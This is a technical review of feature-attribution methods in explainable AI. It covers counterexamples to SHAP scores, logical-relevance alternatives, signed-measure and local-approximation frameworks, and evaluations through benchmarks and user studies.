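An irrelevant feature can even have the largest score. In an example from Marques-Silva and Huang, four features are each 0 or 1, and the output is 1 only if x₁ = 0 and exactly one of the other three equals 1. At (0, 0, 0, 0) the output is 0, and it would stay 0 if x₁ changed, because x₂, x₃ and x₄ are all 0. But x₁ scores 0.172, while each of the others scores −0.120. The score for x₁ is high because the output can be 1 only when x₁ = 0, so fixing x₁ at 0 raises the average output from 3/16 to 3/8, even though the output here is 0.

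### How often this happens

Marques-Silva and Huang checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features at each of their 16 inputs, with all inputs equally likely. They report the share of functions with a problem at one or more inputs. Dividing the number of problems they recorded by the 1,048,544 combinations of function and input gives an upper limit on the share of combinations affected.

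| Problem | Functions affected | Combinations affected, at most |
|---|---|---|
| An irrelevant feature has a non-zero score | 99.7% | 74.6% |
| An irrelevant feature outranks a relevant one in absolute score | 61.7% | 10.0% |
| A relevant feature scores zero | 11.9% | 4.1% |
| A relevant feature scores zero and an irrelevant one doesn't | 4.0% | 0.5% |
| An irrelevant feature has the largest absolute score | 1.9% | 0.2% |

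Non-zero scores for irrelevant features are therefore normal, while the most striking reversals are rare. Most of these functions are also nothing like trained models. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) proves that examples of each problem exist for any number of features above two or three, but not how common they are.

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (Huang and Marques-Silva, 2023) provides more realistic evidence. It examines two decision trees adapted from publications, one for diagnosing meningitis and one for judging whether a fruit is ripe. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one at 151 of 768 possible inputs (20%) in the first tree and at 82 of 486 (17%) in the second. In five decision diagrams built from public data sets, this happened at 11.5% to 33% of the inputs tested. The paper weights all possible inputs equally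 when computing the scores, so the figures could differ under the distribution of real patients.

The meningitis tree gives a positive diagnosis to a patient who is over five years old, lives in a rural area, and has neither vomiting nor petechiae (a rash of small spots). The patient's age together with either the rural area or the absence of vomiting guarantees this diagnosis. The absence of a rash is irrelevant, yet it scores −0.143, while the rural area and the absence of vomiting score only 0.045 each. As with the debt, the negative score can be interpreted sensibly, because a rash alone would have guaranteed the diagnosis.

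Huang and Marques-Silva also found two inputs to this tree for which a relevant feature, the patient's area, scores exactly zero while irrelevant features get nonzero scores. But those nonzero scores are at most 0.0004 in magnitude, so nobody reading them would think those features important.

### Misleading scores or a different measure

One reply to all these examples is that Shapley values measure how a feature changes the expected output, while logical relevance concerns whether the feature has a part in guaranteeing the decision. On this view, it is correct both to give the feature a Shapley value of −1/8 and to call it irrelevant.

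Huang and Marques-Silva reject this objection. An irrelevant feature plays no part in guaranteeing the decision and belongs to no minimal set of changes that reverses it. They say it would "mystify" them if the scores had any meaning that didn't mislead decision-makers in such cases. They also cite a 2010 paper by Erik Štrumbelj and Igor Kononenko, who introduced an early form of these scores and wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero. Huang and Marques-Silva argue that the counterexamples refute this claim if "influence" has its ordinary meaning. They add that one counterexample is enough, because a sound theory has none.

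Their counterexamples refute the claim that a zero score identifies the features that played no part in a decision. The regression tree should also worry people who accept the reply, because x₁ scores zero even though learning it changes the expected output, whether it is learned first or second. The two changes cancel out, and a user can't tell this from a real absence of effect.

The counterexamples show that the scores can disagree with logical relevance, but not that they are wrong about changes in the expected output, which is what the formula computes. They would refute a theory that predicted agreement with logical relevance, but the Shapley axioms don't imply such agreement. It is plausible that people will draw the wrong conclusions from the scores, but the evidence for this consists of computed scores, not experiments with decision-makers. In their 2026 overview, Létoffé and colleagues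 want researchers to reassess the most significant conclusions of the many publications that rely on SHAP. Whether a given conclusion is in doubt depends on what its authors inferred from the scores.

One weakness of logical relevance is that it treats every possible input alike, however unlikely. Suppose a bank's model approves everyone except people whose recorded age is 130. Age is then the only relevant feature in every approval. Citing age is logically correct, but it would tell an ordinary applicant very little.

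### Changing the value function

In 2023 Marques-Silva and Huang called the use of Shapley values in explanation "fundamentally flawed". Their later work with Olivier Létoffé blames the value function instead, as *The Explanation Game* (2025) also does. Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula and replace the average output with a test of whether the known features guarantee the decision:

v(S) = 1 if the values of the features in S guarantee the decision, and 0 otherwise.

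A feature's score is the probability that it settles the decision when the features are revealed in random order. Political scientists use the same calculation, the Shapley-Shubik index, to measure the power of voters. In both the loan example and the regression tree, x₁ now scores 1 and x₂ scores 0.

Létoffé and colleagues prove that a feature's new score is zero if and only if the feature is irrelevant. Learning more features can't destroy a guarantee, so a feature contributes either 0 or 1 to each coalition, and its contributions can't cancel out. A score of zero therefore means that the feature never completes a guarantee, which happens exactly when it belongs to no abductive explanation.

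Relabeling the outputs also doesn't change the scores, as long as the output being explained remains distinct from the others. So the scores work for decisions without a numerical order, such as "approve", "refuse" and "refer to a colleague".

The new scores have these properties, but they satisfy completeness and linearity only for v, not for f. They add up to 1 whether the model's output is far above its average or barely above it, and doubling the output leaves them unchanged. They are never negative, so the applicant with debt could not tell from them that the debt counted against the application.

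The new scores are also harder to compute. For certain Boolean circuits, ordinary SHAP scores take polynomial time, but Létoffé and colleagues prove that computing the new scores is NP-hard. Because of the guarantee about zeros, anyone who could compute the scores quickly could also quickly decide which features are relevant, and that problem is NP-complete for these circuits. If the model is given as a complete table of inputs and outputs, computing the scores takes polynomial time in the size of the table, but the table grows exponentially with the number of features.

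sSHAP, a variant that takes less computation, replaces the model with one that returns 1 if the decision stays the same and 0 if it changes, then runs the usual SHAP software. Létoffé and colleagues tried it on six small decision trees with 112 inputs in total. SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one at 43 inputs, and sSHAP did so at none. However, the trees came from earlier work on SHAP's failures, and sSHAP has no general guarantee. In the loan example, sSHAP changes nothing because the model already returns 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, so debt still gets −1/8.

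For larger models, the tool nuSHAP estimates the new scores by sampling orders of the features. When it can't check a guarantee for all inputs, it checks only a sample, such as the training data. Using a sample avoids the problem of the 130-year-old, but with continuous features it runs into the same exact-matching problem as conditional value functions. If nobody else in the sample shares any of the applicant's values, every feature appears to guarantee the decision by itself, so all the features get equal scores.

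In their overview, Létoffé and colleagues compare the feature rankings of nuSHAP and SHAP on eleven data sets, using a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives most weight to the top features. The average overlap was 0.84 on a data set of iris flowers and about 0.7 on another small data set, but below 0.55 on the other nine, including zero on images of handwritten digits. They conclude that there is "essentially no correlation" between the two tools, which is too strong for the first two data sets. Low overlap also can't show which ranking is better unless one already accepts logical relevance as the standard. nuSHAP took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per explanation on tables of data and 49 seconds on the digits, where SHAP took 281. Exact computation remains an open problem.

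### Two repairs with different rankings

More than one value function gives zero credit to exactly the irrelevant features. *Shapley Revisited* (2025) studies a similar problem for databases, measuring how responsible each stored fact is for the answer to a query. One option is again to give a set of facts the value 1 if it guarantees the answer and 0 otherwise. Another is to count the minimal guarantees the set contains. With this count, the Shapley value of a fact is the sum of 1/|M| over all minimal guarantees M that include it. The paper finds no conceptual reason to think either option gives better explanations, but the second is simpler to compute.

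One can apply both options to one of the two patients in the meningitis tree whose area scores zero. This patient's diagnosis has four abductive explanations: {rash}, {age, neck stiffness}, {age, no vomiting} and {age, area, seizures, headache}.

| Feature | Average output (SHAP) | Guarantee or not | Number of minimal guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rash | 0.137 | 0.574 | 1 |
| Age over five | 0.117 | 0.257 | 1.25 |
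| Neck stiffness | 0.012 | 0.074 | 0.5 |
| No vomiting | 0.012 | 0.074 | 0.5 |
| Seizures | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Headache | 0.002 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| Urban area | 0 | 0.007 | 0.25 |
| No coma | −0.0003 | 0 | 0 |
| Male | 0.0004 | 0 | 0 |

Both new value functions assign zero to the two irrelevant features and to no others. The first ranks the rash well above age, as ordinary SHAP scores do, but the second ranks age first because it appears in three of the four explanations. The first ranking is more useful to a doctor who wants to know which single finding was enough for the diagnosis, and the second to one who wants to know which finding appears in the most explanations.

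## Building attributions without starting from axioms

Létoffé and colleagues changed the value function but kept Shapley's formula, so the Shapley axioms still determine how the credit is divided. Other researchers don't begin with those axioms. Taimeskhanov and Garreau choose scores for very simple models and build up to complicated ones. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, treat an attribution as a simple model that approximates the original over some set of inputs.

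### From a box to a whole model

Suppose income x₁ and length of credit history x₂ both run from 0 to 1, and a model returns 1 inside a rectangular box and 0 outside it. The box covers incomes from a to b and credit histories from c to d. Taimeskhanov and Garreau first consider giving each feature a score of 1 if the applicant's value lies in the box's range for that feature, and 0 otherwise. They then multiply each score by the length of the other side:

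- income scores d − c if it lies between a and b, and 0 otherwise;
- credit history scores b − a if it lies between c and d, and 0 otherwise.

If the box covers incomes from 0.5 to 0.7 and credit histories from 0.1 to 1, an applicant inside it gets 0.9 for income and 0.2 for credit history. The reasoning is that almost any credit history falls within its range, so the narrower range for income does more to explain the output.

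They introduce the lengths to give the scores a magnitude, but linearity also requires something like them. If we cut the box into an upper and a lower half, the model is the sum of the two halves, so income's score must be the sum of its scores for the halves. Without the lengths, income would score 1 for each half, a total of 2, but only 1 for the whole box. With them, it scores 0.45 for each half, which adds up to its score of 0.9 for the whole box.

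The rest of the construction has three steps:

1. Divide the unit square into an n × n grid of small boxes, and replace the model in each box by its value at one corner.
2. Add up the box scores, each multiplied by the model's value in that box. Only boxes in the applicant's own income column give income a score, and each has height 1/n, so income's total is the average of the model's values in that column.
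3. Let n grow. The stepped model approaches the real one, and the sums become integrals:

φ₁ = ∫₀¹ f(x₁, y) dy and φ₂ = ∫₀¹ f(y, x₂) dy.

Income's score is therefore the model's average output over all credit histories, with income fixed at the applicant's value. Statisticians plot this average, called *partial dependence*, to show how a model responds to one feature. It also equals v({income}), the value of income alone, when the value function is marginal and the input measure is uniform.

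The last step assumes that the method is continuous in the model. This means that if the largest difference between a sequence of models and f shrinks to zero, the scores of those models must approach the scores of f.

### Signed measures

A *signed measure* assigns weights to regions of the input space, as a probability distribution does, but the weights may be negative and need not add up to 1. The Riesz–Markov theorem, a classical result that Taimeskhanov and Garreau apply to attributions, covers every linear method that is continuous in the sense above, for continuous models on the unit cube. For each feature i and each input x, there is exactly one signed measure μᵢ,ₓ such that

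φᵢ(x, f) = ∫ f(y) dμᵢ,ₓ(y) for every such model f.

Choosing such a method is therefore the same as choosing a family of signed measures, where the score of a box is the weight a measure gives it.

These signed measures are different from the input measure, which is the single probability distribution an analyst chooses to replace absent features. Each signed measure belongs to one feature of one applicant and describes the entire method, including how it uses the input measure. With Baseline Shapley, for example, the input measure puts all its probability on the baseline x′, while the signed measure for income has weights at four points.

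| Score of x₁ in a model with two features | Signed measure for x₁ | Total weight |
|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | Income fixed at x₁, credit history distributed as among all applicants | 1 |
| Conditional average | Income fixed at x₁, credit history distributed as among applicants with that income | 1 |
| Coefficient of a linear model | Twice the uniform distribution of income, credit history fixed at 0 | 2 |
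| Coefficient times feature value | Weight 1 at (x₁, 0) | 1 |
| Baseline Shapley | +½ at (x₁, x₂) and (x₁, x′₂), −½ at (x′₁, x₂) and (x′₁, x′₂) | 0 |

The first four rows come from Taimeskhanov and Garreau, who also list a version of partial dependence that draws each remaining feature separately. The last row follows from the Shapley formula. The third row gives the right coefficient only if the model returns 0 at the origin, because adding a constant b to the model adds 2b to the score.

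The last column shows the score of x₁ when the model returns 1 for everyone. The dummy axiom requires this score to be zero, so a method whose measures have only positive weights violates the axiom unless all its scores are zero.

Integrated gradients, gradient × input and the plain derivative have no such measures, because adding a small, rapid oscillation to the model's output can change their scores by any amount. The theorem therefore does not cover some of the most popular linear methods.

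### Testing the construction on the unit square

For f = x₁x₂, the construction gives scores of x₁/2 and x₂/2, so an applicant at (½, ½) gets ¼ for each feature, a total of ½. This violates both forms of completeness. With a zero baseline, the total should be ¼, because the output at that point is ¼. With a uniform input measure, the total should be 0, because the average output over the square is also ¼.

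The result for f = x₁ is harder to defend. Income gets a score of x₁, and credit history gets ½ for every applicant, even though the model ignores it. For an applicant with an income of 0.3, credit history therefore scores higher than income, the only feature the model uses. Taimeskhanov and Garreau deliberately gave up the dummy axiom, but few applicants would accept a score for an ignored feature as a more flexible explanation.

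Subtracting the average output from every score, called *centring*, fixes this. For f = x₁ the scores become x₁ − ½ and 0, and in any model a feature that never affects the output now gets zero. Centring still fits the framework because Taimeskhanov and Garreau allow signed measures. It subtracts a uniform weight over the whole square from each feature's measure, which brings the total weight to 0.

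Completeness still fails. For f = x₁x₂ the centred scores are x₁/2 − ¼ and x₂/2 − ¼, and the amount missing from their total is

(x₁x₂ − ¼) − (x₁/2 + x₂/2 − ½) = (x₁ − ½)(x₂ − ½).

At (1, 1) each feature scores ¼, for a total of ½, but the output is ¾ above its average. The missing ¼ is the interaction between the two features. Centring therefore restores completeness only for models without interactions.

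*Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues, 2024) places many explanation methods in a framework that shows this difference. Functional ANOVA is a statistical technique that splits a model into an average, an effect for each single feature and further terms for interactions. The centred scores are the single-feature effects. The Shapley value also gives each feature an equal share of every interaction it belongs to, which here adds ⅛ to each score and gives ⅜ and ⅜. Making the centred scores complete requires a choice about how to divide the interaction, and Baseline Shapley and integrated gradients already differ in how they divide interactions.

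### Whether the box score is an axiom

Taimeskhanov and Garreau start with boxes because a box is a model for which "we can be confident in the explanation". But several linear, continuous methods give different scores even for a single box. The table shows their scores for an applicant inside the box that covers incomes from 0.5 to 0.7 and credit histories from 0.1 to 1.

| Method | Income | Credit history |
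|---|---|---|
| Taimeskhanov and Garreau's box score | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| The same score, centred | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| Shapley value with a uniform input measure | 0.76 | 0.06 |
| Baseline Shapley with a zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The first three methods assign more importance to income because they average over the whole square, and most of the square meets the condition on credit history. Baseline Shapley compares the applicant only with (0, 0), where both conditions fail, so both features have to change and they receive equal attributions. Examining the model more closely won't show which comparison a user wants.

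Choosing a box score constrains the method more than any one of the usual axioms does. The dummy axiom, for example, leaves many methods possible, while the scores of all boxes, together with linearity and continuity, determine the score of every continuous model. Shapley's uniqueness proof has the same structure, with unanimity games in place of boxes. Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep the extension by linearity but choose the scores directly instead of deriving them from completeness, symmetry and the dummy axiom.

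Building attributions from signed measures instead of axioms guarantees consistency, since any family of signed measures defines a working method and no later demand can contradict an earlier one. A user can also check the starting point on concrete cases. But the only argument for choosing the first row of the table over another is the claim that it is natural, and no theorem supports that choice.

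### Neural networks and evaluation metrics

The integral has a convenient form for ReLU networks, whose units replace negative values with zero. Such a network is linear within each of its regions, and the average of a linear function over a region equals its value at the region's centre of mass. When the weights are positive, Taimeskhanov and Garreau therefore get

φᵢ = Σ (weight of the region) × (the region's linear function at its centre of mass),

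where the sum runs over all regions, and both the weight and the centre of mass come from the measure for feature i. Signed measures need an extra term for regions whose positive and negative weights cancel.

If f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) and an applicant's income x₁ is 0.8, the output is positive when credit history x₂ exceeds 0.2. Under the uniform measure, that region has weight 0.8 and is centred at a credit history of 0.6, where the linear function equals 0.4, so income scores 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The other region contributes nothing because the output there is zero. The same formula works for decision trees and random forests, whose regions are boxes. Large networks can have too many regions to list. For models with many features, the software that accompanies the paper estimates the integral by sampling.

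Taimeskhanov and Garreau also ask which measures make an attribution do well on an evaluation metric. They take a linear model w·x, count a feature as important if its weight is large enough, and say that an attribution retrieves a feature if the absolute value of its score is at least α. *Recall* is the share of important features that the attribution retrieves. Each feature's measure is a probability distribution that stays the same for all inputs, so the feature's score is w·mᵢ, where mᵢ is the mean of that distribution. They can therefore search over means, which are points in the cube, instead of over distributions. Recall is perfect exactly when |w·mᵢ| ≥ α for every important feature.

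Useless scores can easily achieve high recall. For the model 2x₁ with both features uniformly distributed, the means are (½, ½) and both features score 1. With α = ½, the attribution retrieves both the important feature and the unused one. *Precision*, the share of retrieved features that are important, is only ½ here. Taimeskhanov and Garreau state that any choice that maximises precision also maximises recall, but an attribution that retrieves only one of two important features has perfect precision and a recall of ½.

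They acknowledge that the result requires a known right answer for each feature and identifies only the means, which many distributions share. The best means also depend on the model. In a ReLU network, the weights differ between regions, and there may be no set of means that suits every region.

### Attributions as local approximations

Han and colleagues define an explanation as the best approximation to a model near the input x being explained. An analyst chooses a class of simple models, a *neighbourhood* (a probability distribution over altered versions of x) and a loss that measures the mismatch between two models. The explanation is the simple model with the smallest average loss over the neighbourhood. If this model is linear, its weights are the attribution. The loss must be zero only when the two models agree throughout the neighbourhood, at least up to a constant.

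Han and colleagues show that eight methods fit this description, using zero as the baseline for those that need one. C-LIME is a version of LIME for continuous features.

| Method | Neighbourhood | What the linear model has to match |
|---|---|---|
| C-LIME | x plus Gaussian noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | x plus Gaussian noise | Derivatives |
| Plain derivative | x plus noise that shrinks to nothing | Derivatives |
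| Integrated gradients | x multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1 | Derivatives |
| Gradient × input | x multiplied by a number that approaches 1 | Derivatives |
| LIME | x with some features set to 0, and more weight on versions close to x | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | x with some features set to 0, under the Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | x with one feature set to 0 | Drop in output |

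The rows about derivatives hold because the constant with the smallest mean squared distance from a varying quantity is its average. A linear model has constant derivatives, so the best match is the average derivative over the neighbourhood, which is what SmoothGrad computes. For integrated gradients, the linear model has to match the derivative with respect to each feature's multiplier, which is xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Averaging this along the line from 0 to x gives the usual formula. All features must share one random multiplier, because separate multipliers would give ⅓ and ½ for x₁x₂² at (1, 1) instead of ⅓ and ⅔, and the scores would no longer add up to 1.

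The function f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x) rises to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2, the derivative is 0 because the function is flat there. SmoothGrad with a standard deviation of 1 gives about 0.16, because it averages the derivative over noisy inputs and about 16% of them fall below 1, where the slope is 1. Integrated gradients gives 1, because it adds up the derivative from 0 to 2. On this view, the three methods disagree because they approximate the function over different neighbourhoods.

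It also suggests why complete and linear methods can mislead someone who asks about local behaviour. The applicant wants to know what happens within a distance δ of x, but integrated gradients and KernelSHAP fit the model over inputs that extend to the baseline.

DeepLIFT doesn't fit the function-approximation framework because it can give different scores to two networks that compute the same function. LIME and KernelSHAP fit only loosely when features are continuous, because their linear models receive a list of which features are switched on instead of the feature values. Han and colleagues acknowledge that this is not true function approximation.

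They checked the correspondence on data on life expectancy by country and on home-equity credit applications. For seven of the methods, they compared the output of standard software with the matching approximation, using 100 inputs at a time, and the two were very similar.

### No method fits every neighbourhood

Han and colleagues call their main result a *no-free-lunch theorem*. Let d be the smallest worst-case loss over all inputs that any model in the simple class can achieve. However well an explanation fits f in one neighbourhood, its largest loss in some other neighbourhood is at least d.

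The proof uses the input where the explanation fits worst. The explanation's loss there is at least d, because no simple model has a worst-case loss below d. We then take the straight line from x to that input as the new neighbourhood.

If the simple models are straight lines and the loss is the absolute difference, the best overall line for the function above on inputs from 0 to 2 is x/2 + ¼. It is wrong by ¼ at 0, 1 and 2, so d = ¼. The constant 1 is a perfect explanation between 1 and 2, but it is wrong by 1 at x = 0.

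Han and colleagues conclude that looking for the best explanation is futile until one specifies the neighbourhood. This is sound advice, but their theorem gives it only modest support. The second neighbourhood may extend to inputs very far from x, so the theorem doesn't show that an explanation fails on other inputs close to x. The theorem also applies to any simple model of a complicated function, whether or not anyone uses that model as an explanation. When f itself belongs to the simple class, d is zero and the theorem has no content.

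A good fit in one neighbourhood may reveal little about other inputs, even nearby ones. Günther and colleagues proved this for the plain derivative when the model could be any differentiable function. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves it even when the model must be a polynomial. For any choice of outputs at a finite number of other inputs, some polynomial has those outputs and also has the given output and derivatives at x.

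### A rule for choosing a method

Han and colleagues propose a test called *model recovery* for choosing among the eight methods. If the model being explained already belongs to the simple class, the method must return that model exactly for some setting of the method's noise. They treat this as a sanity check, since an explanation should describe an already simple model correctly.

Their advice depends on the type of data:

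- *Continuous features*: use the plain derivative, SmoothGrad or C-LIME, which return the weights w of a linear model w·x. The other five return each weight times the feature's value. Integrated gradients passes the test if one leaves out the multiplication by x.
- *Binary features*: use LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion, because adding continuous noise to a binary feature makes no sense.
- *Features with several discrete values*: design a new method with suitable noise, because none of the eight is suitable.

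Their second objection to methods that only switch features on and off is that these methods can miss how a function changes between the two values of a continuous feature. For example, sin(πx) rises to 1 between x = 0 and x = 1 but is 0 at both, so these methods find no effect at x = 1.

The recovery test conflicts with completeness for continuous features. The bank's model, 2x₁ + 3x₂, returns 7 at (2, 1) and 0 at the zero baseline. The test requires scores of 2 and 3, while completeness, linearity and the dummy axiom together require 4 and 3. Both pairs describe the model correctly, since 2 and 3 are the effects of one more unit of each feature, and 4 and 3 divide the 7 points between the features.

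Sarpong and Commey cite the function-approximation view to support their claim that choosing a method means choosing which axioms to keep. The no-free-lunch theorem isn't stated in terms of axioms, but the recovery test is effectively one, because it requires a method to have a certain property for every model in a class. The test favours slopes over shares of the output, so someone who needs the shares has no reason to adopt it.

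In a further experiment, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked lowest and measured how much the output of a life-expectancy network changed. If a method ranks features well, the output should change little. When they set those features to zero, LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, integrated gradients and gradient × input did best. When they added Gaussian noise instead, SmoothGrad and the plain derivative did best. They found the same pattern on the credit data, with other networks, and when they altered the highest-ranked features. Each group did best on the test that used its own kind of neighbourhood, so the choice of test largely determines which methods do best.

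## Judging an attribution by a stated task

The choice of test can determine which attribution method does best, so a test result means little without a reason for using that test. The obvious reason is that the test matches what the user wants to know. Bilodeau and colleagues propose defining the user's task first and then looking for a method that solves it.

A task defined precisely enough has a right answer. For example, a loan applicant might ask whether raising their income by up to 5%, with nothing else changed, would change their score by at least one point. That question has an answer for every model and every applicant, and the bank can find it by running the model.

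### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues needed correct answers of this kind for their experiments on SHAP and integrated gradients. They made 20 copies of an input and changed the same feature in each, in even steps up to 10% of the feature's range in either direction. If the average output was higher for the half of the copies with higher feature values, they took the correct answer to be that increasing the feature raises the output. This takes 20 model runs per feature. Their SHAP estimates for tabular data combined 100 background inputs with 500 coalition samples, but were still close to random guessing on most tasks.

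Twenty evenly spaced runs can miss a narrow spike in the output. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also give a procedure with a guarantee, for checking whether a model responds to a feature such as a watermark:

1. Choose k features to vary, the largest change δ to allow in each, and the smallest change ε in the output that would matter.
2. Draw m altered inputs at random from the box that these ranges define, and keep all other features fixed.
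3. Run the model on each and subtract its output for the original input.
4. Conclude that the model responds to the features if any difference is not zero.

The paper's main text sets the cut-off in step 4 at ε, but the proof uses zero. With a cut-off of ε, the procedure would never catch a model whose largest change was exactly ε.

If the model ignores the features throughout the box, every difference is zero and the conclusion is always right, so specificity is 1. Now suppose that the output changes by at least ε somewhere in the box, and that the model's steepness is at most L. The output must then differ from the original everywhere within a distance of ε/L from that point. This region is a cube with sides of 2ε/L, and a random draw from a box with sides of δ lands in it with probability (2ε/(Lδ))ᵏ. The procedure fails only if all m draws miss it, so

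sensitivity = 1 − (1 − (2ε/(Lδ))ᵏ)ᵐ.

Bilodeau and colleagues' example is a watermark of ten pixels, with δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1. They say roughly 20,000 runs give over 90% sensitivity, but their formula gives about 22,000. The formula also assumes that the largest change lies well inside the box. If it lies in a corner, only part of the cube is inside the box, so each draw is far less likely to land in the cube. An evenly spaced grid with three values per feature avoids this problem, because every point in the box is within ε/L of a grid point. The table compares the number of runs needed for 90% sensitivity with random draws to the number needed for certainty with the grid.

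| Features varied together | Random draws, largest change well inside | Random draws, largest change in a corner | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 2 | 14 | 57 | 9 |
| 5 | 224 | about 7,200 | 243 |
| 10 | about 22,000 | about 22 million | 59,049 |
| 20 | about 210 million | about 220 trillion | about 3.5 billion |

Direct querying takes very few runs for one or two features but is impractical for 20. If only the limit on steepness is known, the number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, even with a cleverer procedure. Bilodeau and colleagues prove this, including for procedures that use derivatives and choose each input based on earlier outputs. In their example, the lower bound is about 920 runs for ten pixels and doubles with each additional pixel, so a watermark of 100 pixels would take more than 10³⁰ runs.

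A narrower question can take much less computation to answer. If a doctor only wants to know whether the output changes when plain background replaces the whole watermark, one extra run of the model is enough. There are also faster methods for searching many pixels at once, but Bilodeau and colleagues say it is unclear which tasks they provably work for.

Direct querying also requires access to the model, which a bank has but an applicant usually doesn't. The guarantee depends on a value for L, which may be hard to find for a large network. The procedure also doesn't divide a score among the features, so it doesn't help a customer who wants an entire insurance surcharge explained.

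### Tests with known answers

Krishna and colleagues ran the comparison of six methods that Sarpong and Commey cite, and in 2022 they named the low agreement between explanations the "disagreement problem". Disagreement alone doesn't show which method is wrong, since two methods that measure different things can disagree and both be right. Later researchers have therefore looked for cases where they already know the correct answer.

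Bilodeau and colleagues, for example, ran experiments on five tabular datasets and three image datasets, with ten trained networks for each. On some of the tabular datasets, the plain derivative, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than random guessing. On images, every method was close to random guessing. They suspect that networks trained on tabular data can be simple enough for local methods to describe well. They conclude that nobody can tell in advance whether a method will work for a given task without detailed knowledge of the data and the model. A bank would therefore have to test a method on its own model.

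In *AttributionLab*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) set a network's weights by hand to be certain which features it uses. Training a network on artificial pictures doesn't guarantee that it uses all the intended features. One of their trained networks reached 100% accuracy using only the objects near the edge of the picture, although the objects in the centre were meant to matter too.

The main hand-built network counts coloured pixels to find the most common foreground colour in a picture. Each pixel of a given colour counts equally in favour of that colour and against the others. Each method received a score from 0 to 1 for how well its attributions matched these facts, with 0.5 counted as a pass. Integrated gradients failed with a black baseline but passed with the pictures' true background colour, a very dark grey. DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, found the relevant pixels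 but often got the sign wrong. LIME scores groups of pixels, and whether it passed depended on the software that formed the groups.

The result for integrated gradients follows partly from the benchmark's design. Zhang and colleagues call a pixel relevant if adding it to the background, or removing it, changes the output. This definition makes the background the right baseline, and a method that uses a black baseline measures relevance against a different reference. They note that their design agrees with the sensitivity and symmetry axioms, so the benchmark is not a neutral way to compare axiomatic methods with others.

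Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that their network doesn't fully resemble a trained one, and that they tested only certain kinds of image network. A method that fails their test is unreliable for at least one model, but passing doesn't show that it is reliable for others. Sarpong and Commey describe a test that uses trained text classifiers instead. Researchers plant a telltale word in the training data, confirm that the model relies on it, and check whether the method ranks it among the most important words.

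Researchers can also use tasks with known answers to test the metrics they rely on when the answers are unknown. The *insertion* metric adds pixels to an empty picture in order of their scores and measures how quickly the output rises. Zhang and colleagues compared its ranking of attribution methods with the ranking based on the known answers. The rank correlation was 0.42 when the network ignored unfamiliar colours, but only 0.02 when it reacted to them unpredictably, as a trained network might. For *deletion*, which removes pixels instead, the correlation fell from 0.61 to 0.47.

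### Whether explanations help people decide

A correct attribution may not help its reader make better decisions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) tested eight versions of the Shapley value on people who had to judge whether cases were risky. Most of the researchers work at Feedzai, a company that sells fraud-detection software. The 37 participants, only five of them professional fraud analysts, made 3,735 reviews of cases from five data sets, including loan applications and real card payments.

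Participants saw the model's risk score for each case. Most reviews also included a chart of the four features with the largest attributions and short sentences describing them, while the rest had no explanation, for comparison. Participants then decided whether the case was risky, rated their confidence and marked any explanation as clear or confusing.

In the table, an odds ratio of 1 means no difference. The odds ratios for accuracy and confidence are relative to giving no explanation, and those for clarity are relative to the average explanation. To save time, the researchers trained neural networks to predict the Shapley scores. The last column shows how often a network's top feature matched the top feature from a slower reference calculation.

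| What replaces absent features | Accuracy | Confidence | Clarity | Top feature correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 1.04 | 1.20 | 0.57 | 90% |
| Average values | 1.05 | 1.49 | 1.17 | 83% |
| Uniform draws | 0.84 | 1.02 | 0.79 | 86% |
| Marginal draws | 0.76 | 1.11 | 1.18 | 80% |
| Marginal draws, one feature at a time | 1.19 | 1.20 | 1.52 | 82% |
| Conditional draws | 0.99 | 1.58 | 1.23 | 63% |
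| Similar cases with a different decision | 1.02 | 1.55 | 1.25 | 53% |
| Cases with outputs in a chosen range | 0.79 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 90% |

None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy, but the standard errors for accuracy are between 0.14 and 0.23, so the study could have missed a moderate effect in either direction. The abstract says explanations "consistently increased decision confidence", which overstates the results, since uniform and marginal draws made little difference.

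Participants' confidence rose most with the two versions whose networks were worst at identifying the top feature. These explanations often ranked the wrong feature first, so the results are weak evidence about exact conditional scores. They do suggest that an explanation can make people more confident even when it poorly estimates what it is supposed to compute.

Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see a severe risk of *automation bias*, in which people rely too much on a machine's advice. More confidence without more accuracy is a warning sign, but it doesn't show directly that participants followed the model more often when it was wrong. Participants also already had the model's score, so an explanation could improve their decisions only by helping them notice when that score was wrong.

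None of the usual metrics was associated with greater clarity or confidence among participants. Participants were less confident when the attribution was concentrated on a few features, although researchers often assume such explanations are easier to understand.

### Measuring reliability

Users may also want explanations that don't change for trivial reasons. In February 2026, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, proposed an index for this. One makes a small change, such as adding noise to the input, adding a redundant feature, retraining the model or shifting the data slightly, and measures how far the attribution moves. If Δ is the average distance, then

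reliability = 1 / (1 + Δ).

An attribution that never moves has a reliability of 1, and one that moves by an average distance of 1 has a reliability of ½. Sengupta and colleagues report that SHAP and gradient-based methods were often unstable on data that included brain recordings, electricity demand and photographs. Measures of statistical dependence between features and outputs did better, but some of these describe a whole data set rather than explain single inputs, so their stability is not surprising.

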